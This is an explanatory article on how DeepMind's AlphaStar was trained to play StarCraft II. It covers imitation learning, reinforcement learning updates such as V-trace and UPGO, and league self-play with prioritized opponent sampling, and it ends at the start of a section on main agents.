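# AlphaStar's training in StarCraft II and the limits of learning in a fixed game

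## StarCraft II, self-play and the terms used

AlphaStar is a program developed by the AI company DeepMind to play the video game StarCraft II. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, the top league of the game's official online ladder, with each of the game's three races. According to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), it was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game.

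AlphaStar first learned by imitating recorded human games. It then played against other versions of itself for weeks, and training strengthened whatever helped it win. During this second stage its opponents kept getting better, but the game's units, rules and maps stayed the same. Understanding whether a fixed game limits what an agent can learn takes a little knowledge of StarCraft and about a dozen terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

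### A one-against-one game

Blizzard Entertainment released StarCraft II in 2010. It is a real-time strategy game, so players act at the same time instead of taking turns. In the one-against-one games AlphaStar plays, each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units, buildings and strategies. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research and an army. A player loses when all of their buildings are destroyed.

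Most of the strategy follows from scarce resources. Workers take time to gather back what was spent on them, whereas soldiers can fight at once, so a player who builds only workers may be far ahead after eight minutes or may have lost after four. In *StarCraft II*, a paper that presented the game as a testbed for AI research, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) point out that the effects of an early choice may not show until the armies meet, much later. Hidden information makes the choice harder, because a "fog of war" covers the parts of the map where a player has no units. Players have to send a scout to see what the opponent is building, and have to guess in the meantime.

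A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. For each action, AlphaStar chooses one of several hundred kinds of order, which units should carry it out, where on the map, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the main scientific paper on AlphaStar, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, puts the number of possible combinations at roughly 10²⁶ per step. A chess player typically has 30 to 40 legal moves, according to Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). This comparison slightly overstates StarCraft's complexity, because many of the 10²⁶ combinations have nearly the same effect. Even so, a program that chose actions at random would almost certainly never build an air force and fly it well.

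### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, acts, and at some point receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. The agent's policy is the function that maps what it has observed to probabilities over its next action. AlphaStar's policy is a neural network, a very large formula with millions of adjustable weights. Training adjusts those weights to increase the reward the policy collects, so nobody has to write down how to play. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the method as specifying the agent's goal and leaving its behaviour open.

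AlphaStar's designers wanted it to win, so its basic reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no reward before the end of the game. This gives the training algorithm very little information. An agent that loses after several thousand actions gets a single −1, and the algorithm has to work out which of those actions contributed to the loss. This is called the credit assignment problem.

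The usual help is a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present situation if it carries on with its present policy. With AlphaStar's win-or-lose reward it has a simple reading. For a situation *s* and a policy π,

V(*s*) = P(win from *s* under π) − P(loss from *s* under π).

Ignoring draws, a value of 0.4 means that the agent wins 70% of the time from that position. If the estimate rises from 0.1 before an attack to 0.3 just after it, the attack probably helped, and the algorithm can make such attacks more likely without waiting for the final result. The estimate is also learned during training, and early on it is often wrong.

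Textbook reinforcement learning assumes an environment that follows fixed rules and does not respond strategically to the learner. In a two-player game, as Ding explains, another decision-maker controls part of the environment. An attack that wins every game this week may fail next week because the other side has learned to defend against it. The best policy is therefore defined only relative to particular opponents.

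### Self-play

Self-play means training an agent on games against current or past copies of itself. It needs no human partner, and the opponent improves whenever the agent does. An early example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. It started from random moves and, with some hand-made board features added, lost by one point to the former world champion Bill Robertie over forty games. DeepMind's AlphaZero also started from random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that it reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

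Both players see the whole board in all four of those games. StarCraft players commit to a plan while their opponent's is still partly hidden, and in that respect StarCraft is more like rock-paper-scissors than chess.

### What rock-paper-scissors shows

Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. A player can use a pure strategy, such as always playing rock, or a mixed strategy, which picks among the three at random with set probabilities. ("Strategy" is the game theorist's word for a policy.)

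A best response is the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. For example, one mix in the University of Alberta's course notes *rock paper scissors* is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors. Against this mix, always playing paper beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a game. Always playing rock averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so paper is the best response.

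The same arithmetic gives the exploitability of any mix, which is how far its average result falls below the value of the game against the opponent that does best against it. The value of a game is what a player gets on average when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, so a mix's exploitability equals that opponent's average winnings.

| The player's mix (rock, paper, scissors) | Always rock earns | Always paper earns | Always scissors earns | Exploitability |
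|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | −1/3 | +1/6 | +1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some papers, including *Easy as ABCs* (2024), add the two players' figures together, which doubles every number in the last column when both players use the same mix.

If both players use the strategy in the bottom row, neither can gain by changing alone. A set of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does, but it does not guarantee a large win. Against the 50-30-20 player, the equilibrium player breaks even, while the paper player gains 0.3 a game. "Good at the game" can therefore mean being hard to beat or beating the people one actually meets, and the two can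 call for different policies.

*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) considers a player who must play paper exactly half the time. The third row shows the best mix available to that player, which still loses a sixth of a point per game to a good opponent, and practice cannot fix this. A neural network that cannot represent the equilibrium would have the same problem, and so might an agent trained to stay close to human habits, as AlphaStar was.

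Rock-paper-scissors also has no strongest pure strategy, because paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Strategies that beat each other in a circle like this are called non-transitive. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the strategies can be ranked from worst to best. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that such circles often lead to mixed-strategy equilibria, since any predictable strategy has a counter. StarCraft has many of these circles. DeepMind gave the example of three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, each of which is strong against one of the other two and weak against the other.

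Simple self-play can fail when strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that mostly plays rock trains against a copy of itself and learns to play paper. Training against a copy then teaches the paper player scissors, and the scissors player rock again. Each new version easily beats the one before, so the win rate suggests steady progress, but every version has an exploitability of 1, the same as the first. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, but can go round in circles in games with hidden information. StarCraft has hidden information, so AlphaZero's success did not settle whether the same method would work there.

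### Elo and MMR

Players on the StarCraft ladder each have a match-making rating, or MMR, which Blizzard computes from their results. Chess players and most AI researchers use Elo ratings, which rest on the same idea: give every player a number such that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one player beats the other. For players whose ratings are well established, Vinyals and colleagues give Blizzard's model as

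P(A beats B) ≈ Φ((*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ) / 568),

where *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the two ratings and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Equal ratings predict 50%. A lead of 100 points predicts about 57%, a lead of 568 about 84%, and a lead of twice that nearly 98%. The researchers tried their version of the calculation on the last 200 matches of Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked with them, and got 6,334. Blizzard's own system had him at 6,336.

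Only differences between ratings are meaningful, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Vinyals and colleagues set it at one of the game's built-in computer opponents in one chart and at a program that never does anything in others. An Elo figure from one chart therefore can't be meaningfully compared with an MMR or with an Elo figure from another chart.

A more serious problem is that a single rating per player can't represent cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player meet equally often, each wins half of its games and all three get the same rating. The model then predicts an even chance for matches whose results are certain. A rating also doesn't measure exploitability. On a ladder where most people play rock, a player who always plays paper gets the highest rating, yet is as exploitable as a player can be. A high rating is good evidence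 that an agent beats the opponents it has met, but rather weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent who has studied it for weaknesses.

### Two different limits

The worry about unchanging games contains two claims that are easy to run together.

One claim is that a fixed game limits how well an agent can play it. This is clearly true of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who picks each move at random with equal probability is at the game's equilibrium and can't become any harder to beat. StarCraft must have an equilibrium too, but nobody knows what it looks like, and an agent could improve for a very long time before getting near it. The agent could also stop far short for reasons that have little to do with the game being fixed, such as cycling through strategies without improving overall or running out of computing power. So the first question is whether the game itself ever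 becomes what limits the agent's skill.

The other claim, about breadth, is that a fixed game limits the range of tasks an agent learns to do. AlphaZero's algorithm mastered three board games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each, and nothing in that procedure would teach the chess copy to play Go. Even within StarCraft, DeepMind trained a separate network for each race. A general method can thus produce very narrow agents. Evidence against the claim about breadth would be transfer, meaning better performance or faster learning on a task the agent did not train on.

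DeepMind called the combination of learning and self-play "a powerful paradigm of open-ended learning". Opponents who keep learning can keep posing harder problems, but in a static environment, one whose possible variations form a fixed set throughout training, those problems are all still within StarCraft. An agent might get better at the game indefinitely without learning to do anything else, so its learning could be open-ended in skill but not in breadth. The second question is whether this happens.

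## How a single AlphaStar agent was trained

AlphaStar's networks for the three races share one design, and each was trained in two stages, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning against other agents. Human play also shapes the second stage, and keeping an agent close to human habits might stop its improvement well short of the best play the game allows.

### What the agent observes and what it can do

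AlphaStar receives data from the game rather than the pixels on the screen. According to Vinyals and colleagues, at each step it gets a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with each one's type, owner, position, health, attack cooldown and current orders. It also gets a 128 × 128 grid of the map, which marks the height of the ground, what is currently visible, and where units can walk or build. The rest of the input is a few single numbers, such as the player's minerals and the time.

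The agent also has a camera that covers a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, and it must use actions to move the camera. If its army sees an enemy unit outside the camera, the list leaves out most details, including the unit's health. Enemy units in the fog of war do not appear. The earlier version of AlphaStar that DeepMind announced in January 2019 had no camera and in effect played with the whole map in view.

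For each action, the agent chooses a type of order, the units to carry it out, and a target, which is either a unit or a point on a 256 × 256 grid. It also chooses whether to queue the order behind earlier ones, whether to repeat it, and how long to wait before observing the game again. For example, an action might order six particular Stalkers to attack the top of a ramp, with the next observation a third of a second later.

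Waiting between actions makes learning easier because it leaves fewer decisions to sort into good and bad. StarCraft advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so a ten-minute game has more than 13,000 steps. AlphaStar waits 370 milliseconds on average, so it makes only about 1,600 decisions in that time. However, the agent can't see the game while it waits, occasionally for several seconds. In live games, about 110 milliseconds more pass between the game producing an observation and executing the agent's action. If something happens halfway through an average wait, the agent therefore takes about 300 milliseconds to respond.

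A separate monitoring layer limits the agent to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. This figure does not convert directly into the actions per minute that StarCraft reports. Vinyals and colleagues found that, by the game's count of effective actions, the final Protoss agent averaged 187 a minute and peaked at 587, while human players averaged 165 and peaked at 1,814.

People disagree about whether these limits make the match fair. Dario Wünsch, the professional player on the team, called the agent's control "excellent and precise" but did not find it superhuman. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), who rebuilt AlphaStar on a small scale, argue in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* that differences in action rate, camera use and accuracy still put people at a disadvantage. They add that picking units from a list is much easier to learn than finding them on a screen.

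The objection has some merit. AlphaStar can select units anywhere on the map, and the list shows information a person has to remember or work out, such as the attack cooldowns of enemy units. But its aim inside the camera view is coarser than a human's. Vinyals and colleagues also think the agent makes little use of its extra abilities, because it learned its habits from people who lack them.

### The network

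The network turns a list, a grid and some individual numbers into one action. It processes each kind of data with a component suited to it, combines the results, and then builds the action part by part.

The unit list goes through a transformer, the type of network that also underlies most language models. Its central operation is self-attention, which rewrites the description of each unit in the light of all the others. For every unit *i* the network computes a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a content vector *x*ᵢ, each of which is a short list of numbers. The unit's new description is a weighted average of everyone's content:

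*x*ᵢ′ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ, with *w*ᵢⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the query and the weights for each unit add up to 1. If a Stalker's query matches the key of a nearby Immortal, the Immortal contributes heavily to the Stalker's new description. Training determines which units match. AlphaStar does this in three successive layers with 128 numbers per unit, according to *Perceiver IO* (2021), which replaced this component with a different one.

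The map grid goes through a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every location to pick up local patterns such as a narrow ramp. But the grid contains little information about the units, and the unit list gives their coordinates without the terrain. Vinyals and colleagues introduced scatter connections, which combine the two by copying a summary of each unit into the grid cell where it stands. Each summary is 32 numbers long, according to Yekun's technical notes, *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (2019). The convolutional network can then respond to units and terrain together, such as a group of tanks on high ground.

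All of this describes a single moment, but the agent also needs a memory, because a scout may have seen an enemy building two minutes ago. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, provides it. At every step, the LSTM combines the new observation with its own previous state, and learned "gates" control how much of the old state to keep. AlphaStar's LSTM has three layers of 384 units.

The memory may matter less than expected, at least for imitation. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained new agents only on recorded games, using an improved version of the same network. Most of their agents had no memory, yet the best ones won 90% of their games against AlphaStar's original imitation agent.

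The network then chooses the action. It could not list 10²⁶ combinations and assign a probability to each, so it makes a chain of smaller choices, each of which depends on those before it:

π(*a* | *s*) = π(type | *s*) × π(delay | *s*, type) × π(queue | *s*, type, delay) × π(units | *s*, all of these) × π(target | *s*, all of these).

Here *s* stands for everything the agent has observed and done so far in the game. Once the network has chosen "attack", it can rule out units that cannot attack. Policies of this kind are called autoregressive. Language models produce text in the same way, one word or piece of a word at a time.

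AlphaStar selects units with a pointer network because the number of units changes throughout the game, so the network can't have one fixed output per unit. The pointer network computes a query for the kind of unit to select and compares it with a key for every unit on the list. The better the match, the more likely it is to select that unit. It then updates the query and picks again, up to 64 times. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) points out that this works for any number of units.

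The full network has 139 million weights, but only 55 million are needed to play. Part of the difference must come from the value functions, which are used only during training. Later projects have kept the general layout. *TacticCraft* (2025), for example, builds on DI-Star, a StarCraft agent with the same sequence of encoders, LSTM and action heads.

None of these components is specific to StarCraft, as DeepMind's David Choi points out in his 2020 thesis on AlphaStar. One could train the same design on another game with units and a map. But the claim about breadth concerns whether the trained weights would be useful in that game, and a reusable design doesn't show whether they would.

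### Learning from recorded games

The first stage used 971,000 recorded games, or replays, by players rated above 3,500 MMR, roughly the top 22%. At each step the network received what the human player could observe and assigned probabilities to every part of the next action. Training then made the human's actual choice more likely. The cost for each part of the action was

−log π(the human's choice).

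If the network gave the human's choice a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. It falls to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to zero at 1. The loss does not measure whether a move helps win the game, so a human's blunder counts as a correct answer just as a brilliant move does.

DeepMind partly made up for this with a second round of training on 16,000 games, all won by players rated above 6,200. This raised the Protoss network's win rate from 87% to 96% against the "elite" bot, one of the game's built-in computer opponents.

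On the ladder, the resulting agents reached 3,947 MMR with Terran, 3,607 with Protoss and 3,544 with Zerg, for an average of 3,699, which is higher than 84% of ranked human players. Imitation alone did much better than some researchers had thought possible. *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019), a blog post about the earlier version, contrasts Go, which has at most 200 to 250 moves, with the thousands of decisions in a StarCraft game. Its author had assumed that imitation would need more games than Blizzard could supply. The usual worry is that a small mistake puts the imitator in a position no human player would have reached, where it has no good examples to follow and makes a bigger mistake.

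Still, the ratings are only a little above 3,500, the minimum for a player to be included in the data. Training on the moves of players rated 6,200 did not produce an agent with that rating. Mathieu and colleagues later tried a different remedy. They gave the network each player's MMR as an input during training, then set that input to the maximum when the agent played.

Good players also do different things in the same position. One builds an early air force and another attacks on the ground, and a network that sees only the position has to spread its probability over both. AlphaStar therefore received an extra input during training, a summary of the human player's strategy called *z*. It has two parts:

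- the build order, meaning the first 20 units and buildings the player made;
- the cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present at any time during the game.

With *z* as an input, the network learned what a player following a particular plan would do next. DeepMind set *z* to zero in 10% of training cases, so the network also learned to play without a plan. DeepMind also set *z* to zero when the network played on the ladder.

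### Why trial and error was not enough

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the agent has tried. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to build ground units and control them well. Air units might work even better, but only if the agent can also control them well. At first it will control them badly, and it will have used resources that could have gone into a competent ground army, so it will lose more often. Reinforcement learning, working as intended, then makes the agent less likely to build air units, so it never gets enough practice to learn how useful they can be.

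Choi's thesis gives a more detailed example, the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible and wins games against opponents who have not prepared for it. To use it, a player has to scout the opponent's defences, put up a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloak, and then attack, hide and retreat at the right moments. A player who leaves out any of these steps does worse than one who never tries the strategy.

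If a strategy has five steps and an untrained agent gets each one right by chance 1% of the time, it gets all five right in one game out of ten billion. At the training speed Vinyals and colleagues report, an agent would play roughly 60 million new games in the 44 days of training, so it would probably never carry out the whole strategy.

This limit on skill arises because the agent fails to find a better strategy that the game already allows, not because the game is fixed. When an agent stops improving in self-play, that is therefore weak evidence that it has nothing left to learn from the game.

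AlphaStar's designers used human data in three ways to get around the problem. First, each agent started reinforcement learning with the weights from the imitation stage, so it could already build every unit in the game and use it roughly as people do.

The second way was to give the main agents (those trained to beat every opponent) a *z* taken at random from a human game and reward them for following it. For the build order, these extra rewards, called pseudo-rewards, depend on the edit distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another. If the plan is "Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator" and the agent builds "Pylon, Assimilator", the distance is 1. For the cumulative statistics, the pseudo-rewards depend on the Hamming distance, which counts mismatches. If the human had Stalkers and Void Rays and the agent has Stalkers and Immortals, the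 distance is 2, because the agent lacks Void Rays and has Immortals that the human did not.

An agent whose *z* includes Void Rays has a reason to build them even while it loses with them, so it gets the practice that the ground-unit agent never had. Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of only 25%. The agents also trained without any *z*, which left them free to choose their own strategy.

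The third way was a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. If *p* is the imitation policy and π the current one, then in a given position

KL(*p* ‖ π) = Σₐ *p*(*a*) log (*p*(*a*) / π(*a*)).

Suppose the imitation policy chooses an air unit 10% of the time and a ground unit 90% of the time. The penalty is zero if the current policy chooses them at the same rates, 0.14 if it has cut air units to 1%, and 0.60 if it has cut them to 0.01%. The penalty keeps growing as an option's probability approaches zero, so a few early defeats are unlikely to eliminate a common human strategy.

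Liu and colleagues think AlphaStar relied too heavily on human data and so was more likely to imitate people than to discover new strategies. The concern is fair, and it applies most to strategies that no human uses. The starting weights don't help an agent play those strategies, *z* never specifies them, and the penalty discourages them. Enough extra wins can outweigh the penalty, so the agent can still move away from human play, but probably in small steps from something people already do. Vinyals and colleagues describe the human data as critical to good performance, and their experiments without it support this. Without that data, an agent might never discover air units, which would also limit the new strategies it could find.

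The method also needs a large supply of human games and someone who knows the game well enough to decide what *z* should contain. AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go without either.

### Learning from wins and losses

The main reward was the result of the game. Many reinforcement learning systems discount rewards, making them worth less the later they come. AlphaStar did not, so a win after thirty minutes counted as much as a win after five.

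AlphaStar's learning algorithm belongs to a family called actor–critic methods. The actor is the policy and the critic is the value function. After each action the algorithm compares how things turned out with what the critic predicted, and changes the policy's weights in the direction

(*G*ₜ − V(*s*ₜ)) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

*G*ₜ, the return, is some measure of the reward that followed action *a*ₜ. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make *a*ₜ more likely. If the return is higher than predicted, the bracket is positive and the action becomes more likely; if it is lower, the action becomes less likely. AlphaStar had one value function for the win-or-lose reward and a separate one for each pseudo-reward.

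A value function that receives only the agent's observations makes noisy predictions, because the same attack may win or lose depending on whether an enemy army is hidden in the fog. During training, AlphaStar's value functions therefore received the opponent's observations too. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft agent, explains that AlphaStar's version ran the entire network on both players' observations. The agent still played without hidden information, since the policy never received the opponent's observations and the value functions are not used in real matches.

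#### Learning from slightly old games

Each agent in training played 16,000 games at once. The machines running the games sent their data to a central learner, which used each piece twice, and fetched new weights from it every ten seconds. The policy had usually changed a little by the time the learner trained on an action. Learning from another policy's actions, including those of an older version of the same agent, is called off-policy learning.

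V-trace is a correction for this. It gives each action a weight of

ρₜ = min(π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / μ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), 1),

where μ is the policy that played the game and π is the current one. If an action had a probability of 10% when the agent took it and has 5% now, it counts half. If its probability has risen since, the weight stops at 1, so that no single action can dominate an update.

To estimate how an action affected events several steps later, V-trace multiplies the weights of the steps in between. This product shrinks quickly. If twenty steps each have a weight of 0.8, about 1% of the signal remains, and the agent learns almost nothing about the action from later events.

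This problem is worse in StarCraft because different actions can have nearly the same effect, such as sending a unit to one point or to the point beside it. The probabilities of such actions can shift a good deal without any real change in how the agent plays. Each action also has many parts, which makes the problem worse because the ratio for the whole action is the product of the ratios for its parts. AlphaStar's designers reduced the problem by treating the type of order, the delay and the remaining parts as if they were independent, and updating each group separately.

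They did not correct the value function's training at all. It used an older method called TD(λ), short for temporal difference learning. The critic has to learn from some target, and there are two obvious candidates. The final result is what really happened, but it depends on everything that came later, including a good deal of luck. The critic's own estimate one step later is steadier, but it may be wrong. TD(λ) mixes them:

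*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + (1 − λ) V(*s*ₜ₊₁) + λ *G*ₜ₊₁,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 only the actual rewards count, and at λ = 0 only the immediate reward and the next estimate do. Leaving out the correction means that the critic partly evaluates a slightly older agent, an error that Vinyals and colleagues accepted in exchange for less noise.

#### The upgoing update

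AlphaStar's designers also introduced a second policy update, called the upgoing policy update (UPGO). It helps when an agent plays well for a while, then makes one terrible decision and loses, which is common in long games. Learning from the final result alone would discourage the good decisions along with the bad one.

UPGO changes the policy in the direction

ρₜ (*G*ᵁₜ − V(*s*ₜ)) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

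where

- *G*ᵁₜ = *r*ₜ + *G*ᵁₜ₊₁ if Q(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) ≥ V(*s*ₜ₊₁),
- *G*ᵁₜ = *r*ₜ + V(*s*ₜ₊₁) otherwise.

(The policy, V and Q also take *z* as an input, omitted here.) Q(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) estimates the value of taking an action, and AlphaStar approximates it as *r*ₜ + V(*s*ₜ₊₁). The condition therefore holds when the agent's next action was at least as good as the critic expected from that position. In that case, UPGO keeps following what actually happened. Otherwise, it stops there and uses the critic's estimate from just before the bad action.

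The last three decisions of a hypothetical lost game serve as an example. First, the agent finds an undefended enemy base, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.4. It then destroys the base, and the estimate rises to 0.6. Finally, it marches its army into a trap and loses, for a reward of −1. The value after the end of the game is 0, as in DI-engine, an open-source library that includes UPGO.

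Working backwards, we start with the third decision, which has an upgoing return of −1. Its Q is also −1, below the critic's estimate of 0.6, so the second decision's return is set to that estimate. The second decision's Q is 0.6, above the critic's estimate of 0.4, so the first decision's return is the same as the second's, 0.6.

| Decision | Critic's estimate before it | Final result | TD(λ) target, λ = 0.5 | Upgoing return | Upgoing return minus estimate |
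|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the base | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
| 2. Destroys it | 0.4 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 3. Walks into the trap | 0.6 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |

UPGO makes the first two decisions more likely and only the third less likely. If the return were the final result instead, the last column would read −1.1, −1.4 and −1.6, and the agent would learn to avoid all three. UPGO still applies the weight ρ, so if the probability of the second decision has halved since the agent made it, its +0.2 counts as +0.1.

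If the third decision had won the game, its Q would have been 1, above the expected 0.6, and all three decisions would have had a return of 1. UPGO is optimistic because it passes good results back to earlier decisions and blocks bad ones. It can reward a poor decision that worked only because the opponent blundered, and it depends on the critic's estimates being roughly right. AlphaStar used it alongside the V-trace update, which does not have this optimistic bias.

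The full training objective was a weighted sum of the policy and value terms for the main reward and the pseudo-rewards, the KL penalty, and a small bonus for varied choices. Apart from the human data, the training signal comes from games against particular opponents. The agent moves towards a best response to those opponents, so if they all favour ground armies, it gets little training in how to stop an air unit such as the Banshee.

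## How the league chose opponents

An AlphaStar agent learns to beat the opponents it trains against, so the choice of opponents largely determines what it learns. AlphaZero trained against a copy of itself. In a game where strategies beat one another in cycles, an agent trained this way may forget how to beat strategies that its copy no longer plays, which DeepMind described as "chasing its tail".

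An agent can give up on air units before it has learned to control them. In plain self-play, its opponent is a copy that has also given them up, so neither side practises defending against them.

DeepMind's solution was to train a group of agents together and keep frozen copies of them from throughout training. It called this pool the league, which is unrelated to the ladder's leagues, such as Grandmaster. The frozen copies, called players, never change, but agents still in training can keep playing against them.

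### Playing against the whole past

The simplest way to use old copies is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays against a past version of itself chosen uniformly at random. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to a 1951 method in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the mix of strategies the other has used so far.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool starts with one rock player, and each new player is a best response to the pool. The second player plays paper. Paper is still the best response to a pool of half rock and half paper, so the third player also plays paper. Scissors now does as well as paper. If ties go to the move that was not just added, the next three players choose scissors, the next three rock, and the next three paper.

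The individual players still cycle, but the pool as a whole gets harder to exploit. Its exploitability is 1/3 with three players, 1/6 with six and 1/12 with twelve. In two-player zero-sum games, the pool's mixture of strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium. The newest player always plays a single move, so it does not converge and its exploitability is still 1.

This limits how far the theorem applies to AlphaStar, because DeepMind entered the newest agents on the ladder, not a mixture of all their past versions. The theorem also assumes that each new player is a best response, but a StarCraft agent only gets somewhat closer to one before the next copy is made. On the other hand, StarCraft players can scout, so a single network can learn to check what the opponent is building and then choose the counter, which is impossible in rock-paper-scissors.

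Fictitious self-play also wastes games. After a few weeks, most of the pool is old players that the agent beats almost every time, and it learns very little from beating them again. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft agents.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

AlphaStar's designers replaced the equal probabilities with prioritized fictitious self-play, or PFSP, which draws past opponents with a probability that depends on how often the agent beats them. If *x*(*B*) is the agent's current probability of beating opponent *B*, then

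P(next opponent is *B*) = *f*(*x*(*B*)) / Σ *f*(*x*(*C*)),

where the sum runs over every candidate *C*. The function *f* turns a win rate into a weight. Vinyals and colleagues used two versions:

- f_hard(*x*) = (1 − *x*)ᵖ, which favours the opponents that the agent finds hardest;
- f_var(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

For example, suppose an agent beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With *p* = 2, f_hard gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. These add up to 0.9, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64 / 0.9 = 71% of the games.

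| Opponent | Agent's win rate | Uniform | f_hard, *p* = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| Even | 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Uniform sampling trains the agent to raise its average win rate. Suppose a new style of play raises the agent's win rates against the easy and even opponents to 99% and 70%, but lowers its win rate against the hard opponent to 5%. The average rises from 53% to 58%, so uniform training favours the new style. With the f_hard weights, the same change lowers the weighted average by about five percentage points, so training discourages it.

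Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to maximizing the agent's worst result instead of its average. The approximation gets closer as *p* increases. In the example, the hard opponent gets 57% of the games at *p* = 1 and 87% at *p* = 4. An open-source version of the league, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, uses *p* = 2.

The worst result matters because an opponent who finds a strategy that beats the agent can use it in every game. In a large league, an agent trained to maximize its average win rate could ignore such a strategy. Suppose the agent beats each of 899 players 90% of the time and always loses to one other. Under uniform sampling, it meets that player in about 0.1% of its games, and learning to win all of those games would raise its average win rate by a tenth of a percentage point. With f_hard and *p* = 2, it meets that player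 in 10% of its games.

But f_hard can waste games too. If an agent loses to an opponent 99% of the time, f_hard gives that opponent almost the highest possible weight. The critic predicts nearly all of those losses, so the results hardly change the policy. Under f_var, such an opponent gets about a twenty-fifth of the weight of an evenly matched one. f_var uses *x*(1 − *x*), the variance of a result that is 1 with probability *x* and 0 otherwise, so it measures how uncertain the result is. The league used f_hard by default and f_var for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling.

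The probabilities change as the agent learns. If its win rate against the hard opponent rises from 20% to 60%, that opponent's share under f_hard falls from 71% to 38%, and the agent plays the even opponent most often. If the agent then forgets how to beat the easy opponent, and its win rate against that opponent drops from 90% to 40%, the easy opponent's share rises from 2% to 47%. PFSP therefore brings back old opponents when the agent starts losing to them again.

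The league's method of choosing opponents depends on current win rates, even for opponents the agent seldom meets. A league of 900 players has about 400,000 possible pairings, so DeepMind ran extra evaluation games on separate machines to keep the estimates up to date.

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) has a weaker theoretical basis than fictitious self-play. The convergence result for fictitious self-play covers a uniform mixture of past policies. Vinyals and colleagues explain why PFSP weights opponents differently but don't prove that it converges, although it did better in their experiments.

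### Main agents and exploiters

An agent can't practise against a strategy that no player in the league uses, however the league chooses opponents. DeepMind compared the problem to practising StarCraft with friends, where a good partner looks for the flaws in one friend's play instead of trying to beat everyone. The league therefore had main agents, which trained to beat every opponent, and two kinds of exploiters. Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole.

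| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in training | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players, by PFSP; 15% past players that cause trouble, by PFSP | Current main agents, or past copies of them | All past players, by PFSP |
| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
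| Return to the imitation weights | Never | After every copy | 25% chance after every copy |

#### Main agents

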